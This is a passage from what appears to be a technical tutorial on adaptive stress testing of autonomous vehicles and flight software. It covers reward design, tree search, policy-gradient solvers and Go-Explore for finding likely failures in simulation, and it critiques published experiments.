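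Both stand-ins also penalize very small disturbances too heavily. The total penalty for a hundred steps at distance 0.1 is 10 under −M and 9.5 under −log(1 + M), but only 0.5 under the Gaussian model. This affects sensor noise, which a solver seldom reduces to exactly zero. In their first scenario, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used tree search to find a collision that scored −131. When they recomputed the reward without the sensor noise, the score rose to −71.

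For a Gaussian model, −M²/2 is a better choice. It is the log-density minus its maximum, so it is never positive, and it ranks rollouts of equal length in the same order as the log-density. It compares failures at different times as if all remaining disturbances took their average values.

The raw log-density can be positive because a density is a probability per unit of acceleration, position or velocity. The area under a bell curve is one, so a narrow enough curve must peak above one. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, the density of the pedestrian's lateral acceleration peaks at about 4, with a logarithm of +1.4. Measured in centimetres per second squared, the same curve is 100 times as wide and peaks at about 0.04, with a logarithm of −3.2.

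This shift doesn't affect comparisons between rollouts of equal length, but failures end rollouts early. With the crosswalk model's raw log-density, the total reward for a collision at step 45 can be about 38 higher than for one at step 30 just because it happens later. Subtracting the peak log-density removes this bonus.

### Robustness as a ready-made distance

If the engineer has written the safety requirement in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about events over time, a distance to failure can be computed from it. This distance is called the *robustness* ρ of a rollout. It is large and positive if the rollout never came close to violating the requirement, small and positive if it nearly did, and negative if it did. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the radius of the largest tube around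 the trajectory in which every other trajectory also meets the requirement.

For the aircraft failure set, with h and v as the horizontal and vertical separations in feet, the standard rules for robustness give

$$\rho = \min_t \ \max\big(h_t - 500,\ v_t - 100\big).$$

The maximum is needed because a failure requires both separations to be too small, and the minimum picks out the worst moment of the encounter. Since AST treats all failures alike, the engineer would use max(ρ, 0) as the miss distance. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* instead rewards the severity of a failure as well as its likelihood.

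Corso and colleagues discuss in their survey how variables with large values can dominate robustness. Suppose two planes are 700 feet apart horizontally and 250 feet apart vertically at their worst moment. These gaps exceed the limits by 200 and 150 feet, so ρ is 200, which depends only on the horizontal gap, and small changes in altitude don't affect it. But the vertical gap has much further to shrink relative to its limit, because its excess is 150 per cent of the limit and the horizontal excess is 40 per cent. Dividing each excess by its limit makes ρ respond to altitude here.

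Normalising by the range of each variable is another option, but Corso and colleagues note that the engineer may not know the range beforehand. One alternative they describe measures robustness separately for each variable and uses a bandit algorithm to learn by trial and error which one to minimise next. The slope of the robustness can also change abruptly where a different variable begins to determine its value, and smooth approximations exist for this. The transformation −exp(−ρ) limits the influence of very safe rollouts, but it is nearly flat far from failure, changing by less than 0.01 between ρ = 5 and ρ = 10.

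Elimelech and colleagues add that robustness needs domain knowledge, can be hard to compute, and generally applies only to continuous signals. Requirements with many parts may also break the smoothness assumptions of some search methods. The survey is a useful guide to these choices. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the search for failures alongside formal methods. A talk at JuliaCon (2025) described it as new and free to download.

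The survey also gives two ways of combining such a distance with likelihood. The first scores non-failing rollouts by distance alone and failures by probability alone. This removes the pull towards average disturbances before the first failure, but the solver has to score whole rollouts because their outcome is unknown partway through. The second subtracts a weighted probability, λp(x), from the distance of every rollout. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes the first method as ideal and the second as possibly easier to optimise. But with densities around 10^-18, λp(x) has no visible effect unless λ is enormous, so a log-likelihood is more practical.

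### How a distance can mislead the solver

The crosswalk penalty uses the distance between the car and pedestrian at the end of the rollout, so a near miss earlier on doesn't reduce it. Suppose the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk and doesn't brake. It passes the crosswalk after 3.1 seconds and is about 21 metres beyond it when the five-second rollout ends. Even if the car missed the pedestrian by 30 centimetres, the penalty is about 310,000. If the pedestrian instead steps out early and makes the car stop 3 metres short, the penalty is only 130,000, although that rollout was much further from a collision. When training exploits this flaw, the final distance falls while replays show more and more cars stopping safely. Using the distance of closest approach fixes this, but the solver then needs either the smallest distance so far as an input or a network with memory.

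A distance can also ignore speed. A car 3 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 0.5 metres per second has six seconds to stop. A car 10 metres away and approaching at 15 metres per second has 0.7 seconds, but a plain distance rates the first as closer to failure. If the best-scoring rollouts are slow, harmless standoffs, time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) may work better. It needs an upper limit for cases where the gap is growing.

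Even a well-defined distance can have *local minima*, where every small change makes the score worse although a failure exists elsewhere. In the crosswalk scenario, stepping out early brings the pedestrian closer to the car at first, but it also makes the car stop. To cause a collision, the pedestrian may have to wait at the kerb, where the driver model does not react to them, until the car is too close to brake. A solver that has learned to make the pedestrian step out early may have to pass through worse-scoring rollouts before it finds this behaviour. Its best distance then levels off above zero, and repeated runs may stop at similar values. Restarting from varied policies helps. So does combining a broad search with local refinement, an approach Corso and colleagues describe.

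The distance itself can be badly scaled. Lee and colleagues measure closest approach in a straight line, but planes enter E when they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Two planes 499 feet apart horizontally and 99 feet apart vertically have failed at a distance of 509 feet, while two planes with one 101 feet directly above the other have not. If planes are 300 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, only the vertical gap keeps them out of E. Closing that gap by 49 feet brings them to the edge of failure but reduces the distance by only 19 feet, while closing the horizontal gap by the same amount reduces it by 43 feet. Dividing each gap by its limit and taking the larger result gives a distance that drops below one exactly when the planes enter E.

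The distance and likelihood terms also need to be scaled relative to each other. In the crosswalk pilot, the likelihood sum has a standard deviation of about 5 across ordinary rollouts. If miss distance varies by about 2 metres across the same rollouts and β is 1, the likelihood term dominates and the solver drifts towards average disturbances. With β at 25, the distance term varies ten times as much as the likelihood term.

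Very large penalties make it harder for the solver to find likelier failures once most rollouts fail. Suppose 999 rollouts in a batch of 1,000 fail and one does not. With α at 100,000, that single rollout gives the returns a standard deviation of about 3,200, and the usual scaling shrinks a likelihood difference of 50 between two failures to 0.016. With α at 1,000, the single rollout contributes a standard deviation of only about 32. A failure rate near 100 per cent with little improvement in likelihood suggests that the penalty is too large.

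Some failures have no natural measure of distance. A program that crashes on a rare combination of inputs may show no sign of trouble one step earlier. Koren and Kochenderfer warn in the Go-Explore paper that a useful heuristic may be difficult or infeasible to build. In a pilot, an uninformative distance takes the same value in almost every non-failing rollout or varies without relation to failure. The search then needs a solver that explores without a heuristic, because the distance would only add noise.

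### Testing the reward before training

The easiest test compares the total returns of three recorded rollouts: a failure, a near miss and a wide miss. The failure should have the highest return and the wide miss the lowest. This test catches the sign errors in the crosswalk papers and takes a few lines of code.

A second test starts from the failure the engineer wrote by hand for the pilot. The engineer multiplies the difference between each disturbance and its expected value by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and runs the simulator each time. The first run uses only the expected values, and the last reproduces the failure. The distance should fall fairly steadily over these 11 runs. A long flat stretch means the distance gives no guidance there, and a rise followed by a fall suggests a local minimum, at least along this path.

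The pilot's random rollouts allow a broader check. You can take the 100 with the smallest miss distances and 100 others at random, and make the same number of small random changes to each. If the first group produces more failures, the distance is informative. If neither group produces any, you can compare how often the changes lead to a large drop in distance, and replay some of the best rollouts to see whether they look more dangerous.

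During training, it helps to log the failure rate, the best miss distance and the likelihood sum separately. The total return can rise because the pedestrian gets closer to the car or because the disturbances become more likely, and only the first brings the search closer to a failure.

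## Running tree search and policy-gradient solvers

Once the reward ranks failures above near misses, the engineer needs a solver to maximise it, and most published AST experiments use one of two. *Monte Carlo tree search* keeps a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried and extends the ones with the best returns. A *policy-gradient* solver trains a neural network to generate disturbances. Tree search is easier to attach to existing software, while a trained network can adjust disturbances more finely and cover many starting states at once.

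### How tree search works

The root of the tree is the starting state. Each branch is a disturbance x, and each node s is the sequence of disturbances that leads to it. For every branch, the solver stores the number of visits N(s, x) and the average return Q(s, x), counting only the rewards from that branch onwards. In the version that Lee and colleagues use, each iteration runs one complete rollout in four stages:

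1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the solver follows the branch with the highest score, then does the same at the next node, until it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds that sequence to the tree as a new node.
3. *Rollout.* It draws the remaining disturbances at random from the probability model until the system fails or the horizon arrives.
4. *Backup.* For each branch on the path, it adds up the rewards q from there to the end and updates the average: Q increases by (q − Q)/N(s, x).

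The score in the selection stage comes from the *upper-confidence formula*,

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to the node. The first term favours disturbances that have led to high returns, and the second favours disturbances that the solver has seldom tried. The exploration constant c sets the balance between them.

Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One branch has 50 visits and an average return of −1,500, while another has 5 visits and an average of −1,600. With c = 100, their scores are about −1,470 and −1,504, so the solver chooses the first branch. With c = 200, the scores are about −1,439 and −1,408, so it chooses the second.

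The exploration constant c is in the same units as the return, so a value from one paper may be useless with another paper's reward. Lee and colleagues set c to 100 for returns of around −1,400 to −2,200. With a crosswalk penalty of 10,000 per metre, the same c would have almost no effect. Even a branch visited only once, at a node visited 2,000 times, would get a bonus of about 276, equivalent to less than 3 centimetres of distance. The solver would keep choosing the first promising branch it found. The standard deviation of the pilot returns is a reasonable first guess for c.

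Acceleration and sensor noise are continuous, so a random draw never repeats exactly. If the solver added a new branch at every visit, it would never return to an old one, and its averages would each rest on a single rollout. *Progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new branch only while the node has fewer than

$$k\,N(s)^{a}$$

of them. (The papers call the exponent α, which here already stands for the penalty.) Lee and colleagues use k = 0.5 and a = 0.85. After 2,000 iterations, the root then has about 320 branches with an average of six visits each. If the solver spread its visits evenly, the tree would be only three or four levels deep, and random draws would set the other 46 or so disturbances of a 50-step rollout. The upper-confidence formula concentrates visits on the better branches, so the tree grows deeper there, but most of each rollout is still random.

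Averaging returns can hide a failure. Suppose one branch has produced one failure with a return of −50 and 99 misses at −1,000, while another has produced only misses at −900. Their averages are −990.5 and −900, so the solver ranks the branch without the failure higher. The tree also doesn't store failures that occur in the random part of a rollout. Lee and colleagues therefore keep a separate record of the best sequence so far, which is worth doing in any custom tree search.

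### Searching over random seeds

In the aircraft experiments, the branches are random seeds instead of disturbances. Tree search suits seeds because it doesn't use any measure of similarity between branches. Choosing seeds uniformly makes the simulator draw disturbances from the probability model, so the rollout stage needs no extra code. The solver returns to a node by replaying its seeds, so each iteration requires a full rollout, and 2,000 iterations of 50 steps can take up to 100,000 simulator steps. If the simulator takes a minute to restart, the restarts add about 33 hours.

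Because the solver cannot fine-tune a draw, it struggles to find very mild disturbances. In the crosswalk scenario, one seed sets all six numbers of a disturbance. A draw with a Mahalanobis distance below 0.5 comes up about once in 3,400 seeds, and a likely failure needs many such draws in a row. This explains why sensor noise remained in the collisions that Koren and colleagues found with tree search.

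A related problem occurred with two pedestrians. A single seed controlled both, so the solver couldn't keep a good move by one pedestrian while changing the other's. The pedestrian who wasn't involved in the collision accelerated sharply, which added a likelihood penalty without helping to cause it. Giving each pedestrian a separate seed would remove this coupling, but the solver would have more combinations to try.

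### Comparisons with random sampling

Lee and colleagues compared tree search with direct Monte Carlo simulation, the blind search described earlier. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, because tree search also needs time for bookkeeping. Each method searched 100 encounters between two aircraft for a near mid-air collision. Monte Carlo found none at any time limit, up to about 2,500 seconds. Tree search found more as the limit increased. In the main experiment, which used 2,000 iterations per encounter instead of a time limit, tree search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters.

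This is good evidence that guided search beats unguided search on a rare failure. It doesn't separate the effect of the tree from that of the reward, because Monte Carlo doesn't use the miss distance while it searches. It also doesn't give a success rate for tree search, because in the other 82 encounters a near collision may have been impossible from the starting state, or the solver may have missed it.

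*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* applies tree search to software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. The software processes the whole plan at once rather than in time steps, so the solver cannot observe its response after each disturbance. The experiment treats each of 12 waypoints, with the wind there, as one step. The solver collects all 12, runs the software once at the end and backs up the reward through the tree. Halfway through each rollout, the solver inserts the best disturbance found so far instead of a random one.

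A failure is a turn whose reported length differs by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. Each method ran the software 5,000 times on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. One baseline was the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a sampling distribution to its best samples so far. Another sampled real routes from a navigation database.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure at run |
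|---|---|---|
| Navigation database | 0 | none |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

Tree search made the software fail in 88 per cent of runs, against 0.1 per cent for Monte Carlo, but most of those failures were probably variations on a few. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and the paper acknowledges that some differ only slightly. Moss's thesis on the same experiment, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), adds that duplicate waypoints cause a failure only with certain neighbouring waypoints. Only tree search found failures with waypoints that were close but not identical. In one, two waypoints about 486 feet apart produced a turn that overshot its end by about 3 nautical miles. Such a finding is more useful to the developers than the total number of failures. The difference between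 a first failure at run 61 and one at run 128 is weak evidence, because the paper reports only one trial of each method and luck could easily account for it.

The reward explains some of this repetition. A run without a failure scores log p − d, where d is a miss distance that becomes negative once the software fails. A run with a failure scores 100 times that amount. With a log-likelihood (log p) of −300, which is within the range plotted for failures, an overshoot of 3 nautical miles has a d of about −750 and scores about +45,000, while an ordinary run with d = 400 scores −700. The exploration constant was 10, so the exploration bonus never exceeded about 30 and does little to move the search away from a severe failure once the solver has found one.

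The multiplication also penalizes mild failures. A discrepancy of 100 feet has a d of about −230, so log p − d is −70 and the final score is −7,000, ten times worse than the ordinary run. At this log-likelihood, a discrepancy must exceed roughly 190 feet to outscore a run with no failure, although the failure threshold is 10 feet. An engineer who copies this reward should replace the multiplication with an additive bonus large enough that every failure outscores every run without one.

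The paper also reports that failures from tree search were on average 13.1 times as likely as those from Monte Carlo, and that failures from the cross-entropy method were 4.5 × 10^-161 times as likely. It defines these figures as ratios of log-likelihoods, but that must be wrong, because the plotted log-likelihoods are all in the hundreds below zero and no ratio between them could be that small. The figures make sense as ratios of likelihoods, which would put tree search about 2.6 units of log-likelihood above an average of only five Monte Carlo failures, on a scale where failures range over hundreds of units. The evidence that tree search finds more failures is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it finds likelier ones.

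### How policy gradients work

A policy-gradient solver trains a neural network as its policy instead of storing individual sequences. The network takes in the current state and outputs the centre of a bell curve for each number in the disturbance. Koren and colleagues train the widths of the curves separately and use the same widths in every state. At each step, the solver draws a disturbance from these curves. After a batch of rollouts, it updates the network to make the better disturbances more likely.

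The worked example in the section on sparse signals measured the advantage against the batch average, which gives every step of a rollout the same credit. Koren and colleagues instead compare each disturbance with the policy's usual choice in the same state:

$$A(s,x) = Q(s,x) - V(s),$$

where Q(s, x) is the expected return after disturbance x and V(s) is the expected return when the policy chooses as usual. Because V(s) changes from state to state, this version can give credit to the particular step that brought the pedestrian in front of the car.

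The solver has to estimate V from its rollouts. *Generalised advantage estimation*, the method that Koren and colleagues use, starts from the surprise at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Suppose the estimated return is −100 before a disturbance and −60 after it, the disturbance has a reward of −2, and γ is 0.99. Then δ is −2 − 59.4 + 100 = 38.6. The pedestrian's move was slightly improbable, but it led to a state from which a likely collision is much easier to reach. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the advantage estimate gives to later steps. At 0, the estimate uses a single δ and relies on V for everything after that step, though V may be wrong. At 1, it uses the whole rest of the rollout, which is accurate on average but noisy. Before the first failure, V can only predict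 the penalty for missing, and the policy drifts towards average disturbances, as described earlier.

A batch gives reliable information only about policies close to the one that generated it. If the solver changes the network too much at once, the new policy may produce disturbances that the batch does not cover. Two common algorithms limit the size of the change.

Schulman and colleagues introduced *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO) in 2015. It limits the *KL divergence* between the old and new policies at each update. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and for two bell curves of the same width σ, it equals the squared shift of the centre divided by 2σ². The crosswalk experiments use a limit of 0.1, which their underlying software calls the "step size". In one dimension, this allows a shift of at most 0.45σ per update, so a policy that has become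 too narrow is slow to recover. Moving the centre by three units takes about 7 updates when σ = 1, but about 67 when σ = 0.1.

PPO, the algorithm that Feng and colleagues used in their crash experiment, dates from 2017 and is simpler to program. It computes the ratio ρ between the new and old probability of each disturbance and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big),$$

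usually with ε = 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. Once a good disturbance is 1.2 times as probable as before, making it more probable still brings no further gain. This isn't a hard limit, because other samples in the batch can push the ratio further. It also applies to each step separately. If all 50 disturbances in a failing rollout become 1.2 times as probable, the whole sequence becomes about 9,100 times as probable. Many implementations therefore also track the KL divergence and stop an update early if it grows too large.

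### Recurrent policies

The first policy-gradient solver for AST required access to the simulator's internal state. Koren and colleagues gave their network each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car, which a black-box simulator may not expose.

Koren and Kochenderfer removed this requirement with a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. Its input at each step is the previous step's disturbance. This is enough in principle, for the same reason that a list of disturbances can represent the state in tree search. The network never receives the car's position, but it can learn how the car usually responds to the disturbances so far. They used a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer with 64 units, a type of recurrent layer that can retain information over many steps.

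Their network can also take the starting state as an input. Each training rollout begins from a different random start, so a single network learns to cause collisions across the whole range of starting states. Without this, the engineer has to divide the range into a grid and train a separate solver at each point. With five starting variables, a grid with two values per variable requires 32 solvers, and using three values per variable raises that to 243.

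### The experiment on starting states

Koren and Kochenderfer tested this in the crosswalk scenario. They varied the pedestrian's position in both directions, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's speed and distance from the crosswalk. The pedestrian started 2 to 6 metres from the centre of the lane at up to 2 metres per second, and the car started 26 to 44 metres away at 8 to 14 metres per second. They split each of the five ranges in half, which gave 32 bins.

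Three solvers ran separately from the centre of each of the 32 bins: tree search, a feed-forward network with access to the simulator's state, and a recurrent network without it. The general network was trained once on random starts from the whole range, then tested from those centres and from starts sampled within each bin.

| Solver | Bins with a collision | Average reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
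| Tree search | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Feed-forward network, one start each | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
| Recurrent network, one start each | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| General network, centre points | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| General network, sampled within bins | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

The recurrent network did about as well as the feed-forward one, so hiding the simulator's state barely hurt performance here. The general network found the most likely collisions by the Mahalanobis measure, even from the centre points, which the other solvers had trained on specifically. But it found no collision from seven of those points, and the single-start recurrent networks had found one from at least five of the seven. These misses matter in a safety test, so an engineer could use the general network first and then run a separate solver wherever it finds nothing.

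The network's 32 out of 32 overstates its reliability. Koren and Kochenderfer sampled several starts in each bin for the network and kept the best result, but ran the other solvers only from the centre point. They don't state how many starts they sampled. If each try succeeded independently at the 78 per cent rate measured from the centre points, three tries per bin would find a collision in about 99 per cent of bins. Sampling also means that the network's result can come from the easiest start in each bin.

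The average rewards are hard to compare as well, because they cover only the bins where a solver found a collision. (A single miss incurs a penalty of at least 100,000, which would bring an average over 32 bins below −3,000.) Tree search has a better average than the single-start networks, possibly because it missed the difficult bins. If the recurrent networks had matched tree search's average on the same 21 bins, an average of −337 on their nine extra bins would produce the −236 in the table.

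The general network's best result levelled off after about 100 training iterations, while the separate recurrent networks were still improving after 500. Those 500 iterations were shared among 32 networks, so each had received only about 16 updates if they trained in parallel. The comparison is fair in terms of total training effort, but it doesn't show which approach would perform better if both trained to completion.

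The total number of simulator steps is unclear. The paper gives a batch size of 500,000 steps and equates this to 1,000 rollouts of at most 50 steps. But 1,000 such rollouts contain at most 50,000 steps, and 500,000 steps would require at least 10,000 rollouts. The 100 iterations therefore used either 50 million steps or at most 5 million. The paper gives no step count for tree search, so the table doesn't show which solver needs less computation. A later section covers experiments that measure this.

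### Settings that matter

The *batch size* affects how likely an update is to have any failures to learn from. Koren and colleagues used 4,000 in their first experiments and found that smaller batches made training too noisy. Counted in steps, a batch of 4,000 is 80 rollouts of 50 steps. If one rollout in 1,000 fails, only about 8 per cent of such batches contain a failure. This rises to 63 per cent with 1,000 rollouts per batch and nearly 100 per cent with 10,000. The tenfold discrepancy in the 2019 paper could therefore affect whether a replication works.

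The *initial spread* of the policy matters most before the first failure. Many software libraries start with a standard deviation of 1 in whatever units the simulator uses. The crosswalk model has standard deviations of 0.1 for lateral acceleration and about 0.32 for the other five numbers. An untrained policy with a spread of 1 would produce disturbances with an average Mahalanobis distance of about 11, compared with 2.35 for draws from the model. It would probably find collisions quickly, but they would be very improbable, and the solver would then have to find likelier ones. A policy with a spread much narrower than the model's may never find a collision.

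The policy's initial spread is easier to control if the network outputs disturbances in units of their standard deviation under the probability model. A policy with a standard deviation of 1 then starts out matching the model, and the engineer can raise it to 2 or 3 if the pilot run found no failures. The likelihood term in the reward must still use the probability model, because using the policy's own probabilities would reward the solver for being predictable.

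Tree search does not need a discount factor. The factor of 0.99 used for the crosswalk networks reduces noise in the advantage estimates, but the engineer should rank the failures found by their undiscounted likelihood.

The *horizon* needs to be tested separately. Koren and colleagues tried 50, 75 and 100 steps for tree search and found that 100 was the shortest that covered the whole encounter. The widening constants for tree search also need checking if the horizon is long. Moss used k = 10 and an exponent of 0.3, which make a node add a new branch on each of its first 28 visits. This works for 12 waypoints but would leave a very shallow tree in a 50-step scenario.

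### Signs of a collapsed search

A policy *collapses* when its disturbances become nearly identical before it has found a good failure. This can look like progress if you check only the mean return. With the flat crosswalk penalty, the mean return climbs from the pilot's −100,118 towards −100,000 while the failure rate stays at zero. The policy's standard deviations usually also shrink, and the rollouts in a batch start to look the same when replayed. Training for longer seldom helps, since a narrow policy can only move in small steps. Restarting with a wider spread, or adding a small reward for keeping the policy random (an *entropy bonus*), is more likely to work.

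The solver can also collapse after it finds a failure. If almost every rollout fails in the same way and the likelihood has stopped improving, the solver has converged on one failure, and others may be more likely. A simple check is to run the solver several times with different random seeds. If the runs end at clearly different likelihoods, at least some of them stopped at a local optimum.

A sudden fall in the failure rate after one update usually means that the update was too large, in which case the KL divergence will spike at that point. Lowering the step limit or enlarging the batch should help, as should saving the policy regularly.

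In tree search, the equivalent sign is that one branch at the root gets nearly all the visits. If this happens before the solver has found a failure, c is probably too small. If the visits are still almost even after thousands of iterations, c is too large, and the solver is doing little more than random sampling.

### Available software

The AST Toolbox is an open-source Python package from the Stanford group that wrote most of the crosswalk papers. According to Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, it contains tree search, policy-gradient and Go-Explore solvers, as well as templates for connecting a simulator. Corso and colleagues note that it builds on OpenAI Gym for the interface and Garage for the learning algorithms.

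Changes in these dependencies have broken the ordinary installation of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Lab's *Adaptive Stress Testing Toolbox*. The lab tells users to install it only through Docker, which runs software together with fixed versions of everything it needs. These fixed versions make the Toolbox suitable for reproducing the published experiments. The package page describes the Toolbox as under active development but lists a version from September 2020, so it is worth checking the repository for recent changes before building a new project on it.

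Other packages are written in Julia. Lee and colleagues published their tree search as AdaptiveStressTesting.jl, and *POMDPStressTesting.jl* (Moss, 2021) contains the software from the flight-management experiment. NASA lists a third, AdaStress, which can also search a collection of failures for patterns that explain them.

An engineer can also run these solvers without a dedicated package. The simulator needs only the three functions described at the start, and any maintained reinforcement learning library can supply PPO. Lee and colleagues give their complete tree search in 44 lines of pseudocode. The parts specific to AST are the reward, the probability model and the control of random seeds, and the engineer has to write most of these for each new simulator even with a package.

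## Searching without a heuristic: Go-Explore

If the pilot finds no failures and no measure of distance works, tree search and policy gradients have little to learn from. Go-Explore records the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and continues the search from there. Ecoffet and colleagues developed it for video games, and Koren and Kochenderfer adapted it to AST in 2020. Their adaptation treats the simulator as a black box but lacks much of what made the original efficient.

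### The original algorithm

Go-Explore groups similar game states into *cells* and stores the cells in an archive. Each cell holds the best sequence of actions found so far that leads to it, with the score and length of that sequence. At first the archive contains only the starting state. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, the 2018 announcement, describes a loop of four steps:

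1. Choose a cell at random, perhaps with a higher probability for promising ones.
2. Go back to that cell.
3. Explore from it, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the new route to a known cell is better than the stored one, replace it.

In the 2019 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues, Go-Explore took 100 random actions after each return, and each action had a 95 per cent chance of repeating the previous one. A route counted as better if it had a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps. This phase used no neural network. A second phase trained one from the best routes, using the backward algorithm described in the next section.

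The usual remedy for sparse rewards at the time was *intrinsic motivation*, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that it had two faults. One, which the archive prevents, is *detachment*, where the solver loses track of a promising area. Suppose the solver starts between two mazes, explores half of the west maze and then wanders into the east one. When it finishes there, it has already used up the bonuses along the route to the unexplored half of the west maze, and its network may no longer be able to reproduce that route.

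The other fault is *derailment*, in which the solver's own random exploration throws it off course as it returns to a promising state. If the route takes 30 actions and the solver gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it arrives in 21 per cent of attempts. Go-Explore therefore adds no randomness until it has reached the state.

The archive can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a failure. In the earlier example, the failure needs five particular disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1 at its step, and blind search needs 100,000 rollouts on average. Suppose the archive has one cell for each number of correct disturbances so far, and the solver chooses among the stored cells with equal probability. With one cell stored, it needs about 10 rollouts to get the first disturbance right. With two stored, it starts from the better one half the time, so it needs about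 20 rollouts to get the second right. The later stages take about 30, 40 and 50, for a total of about 150.

On Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues reported a mean score of 43,763 in 2019, almost four times the previous best and above the human expert score of 34,900. That version built its cells from shrunken screen images. With cells based on the character's position, room, level and keys, the mean rose to 666,474. Their 2021 revision raised that mean to 1,731,645, while the mean with image cells barely changed, at 43,791. They also introduced a successor, which scored 97,728. It learns a policy for returning to cells, so it can train in a game with random variation. Guo and colleagues had independently published a similar policy-based variant in 2019.

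The definition of a cell made a large difference in these games. With image cells, 57 per cent of the runs from 2019 solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, after an average of 640 million frames. With position-based cells, every run solved it, after an average of 58 million. In Pitfall, runs with position-based cells reached all 255 rooms, while runs with image cells reached only 22 and earned no reward, probably because image cells merged situations that require different actions. Runs with finer image cells reached up to 30 rooms before they used up their 50 gigabytes of memory.

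### The version for adaptive stress testing

A black-box simulator may reveal nothing comparable to a game screen. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore identify each cell by the step number and the disturbance at that step:

$$\text{idx} = \operatorname{hash}\big([t, \tilde{x}_t]\big).$$

Here x̃_t is the disturbance after rounding to a bin, and the hash turns the list into a key for looking up the cell. Each cell also stores the disturbances that lead to it. The solver returns to a cell by initialising the simulator and replaying those disturbances.

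The solver chooses its starting cell c with a probability proportional to

$$W(c)\Big(1 + \sum_a \text{CntScore}(c,a)\Big), \qquad \text{CntScore}(c,a) = w_a\left(\frac{1}{n_a(c) + \epsilon_1}\right)^{p_a} + \epsilon_2.$$

The factor in brackets favours neglected cells. It uses three counts n_a: how often the solver has chosen the cell, how often it has seen the cell, and how often it has chosen the cell since doing so last led to a new or improved cell. The published weights w_a are 0.10, 0.30 and 0, so the last count has no effect. The exponent is 0.5, ε₁ is 0.001 and ε₂ is 0.00001.

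| Cell | Term for times chosen | Term for times seen | Count factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 4 times, seen 9 times | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Chosen once, seen twice | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.31 |
| Never chosen, seen once | 3.16 | 0.30 | 4.46 |

If both cells have the same W, the solver is about 3.9 times as likely to choose the untouched cell as the one it has chosen four times. Most of this preference disappears after the first choice, because it comes from dividing by the tiny ε₁ when the count is zero. The factor never drops below 1, so the counts alone can make one cell at most about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as another.

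These weights come from the 2019 tuning on Montezuma's Revenge with image cells. For Pitfall, similar tuning gave weights of 1 for both counts of choices and 0 for times seen, which would give an untouched cell a factor of about 64. Neither set was tuned for a driving simulator, so an engineer should treat the weights as settings to test. The 2021 revision mostly uses a simpler rule that gives a cell seen n times a weight of 1/√(n + 1).

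For Montezuma's Revenge with position-based cells, W favoured cells on the highest level reached so far and shrank tenfold for each level below it. AST has no levels, so Koren and Kochenderfer use an estimate v_c of the return from the cell onwards. Each time the solver adds or updates a cell, it changes the estimate by

$$v_c \leftarrow v_c + \frac{(r + \gamma\, v^{*}_{\text{child}}) - v_c}{N},$$

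and then does the same for the cell's parent, and so on back to the start. Here r is the cell's reward, N is the number of times the solver has seen it, and v*_child is the highest estimate among the cells that directly follow it. Suppose v_c is −60, r is −2, the best child has an estimate of −40, γ is 0.99 and N is 4. The target is −41.6, so v_c rises to −55.4. Taking the maximum helps to keep one good continuation from disappearing in an average over many bad ones, as it can in tree search.

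While exploring, the solver draws disturbances uniformly from the allowed range and ignores the probability model. If the range is three standard deviations either way, one number in a disturbance exceeds +2 standard deviations with a probability of 0.167, compared with 0.023 under a Gaussian model, so five such draws in a row are about 21,000 times as common. But the disturbances are less likely under the model. With six numbers per step, their average Mahalanobis distance rises from 2.35 to about 4.2. The failures therefore tend to be improbable, and the solver has to find more likely versions of them in the second phase.

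The game version of Go-Explore repeats actions, but Koren and Kochenderfer do not mention repeating disturbances. Independently drawn disturbances partly cancel out, so the pedestrian jitters more than they move. Repeating the previous disturbance with probability 0.8 would hold each one for five steps on average, or half a second at the usual time step.

### Different histories in one cell

A step number and one disturbance give little information about the simulator's state. Suppose the pedestrian walks at a constant speed in one rollout, but in another accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for the first second and then holds that speed. After two seconds, the second pedestrian is 1.5 metres further on and moving 1 metre per second faster. If both rollouts have an average disturbance at step 20, they share a cell, and the archive keeps only one history.

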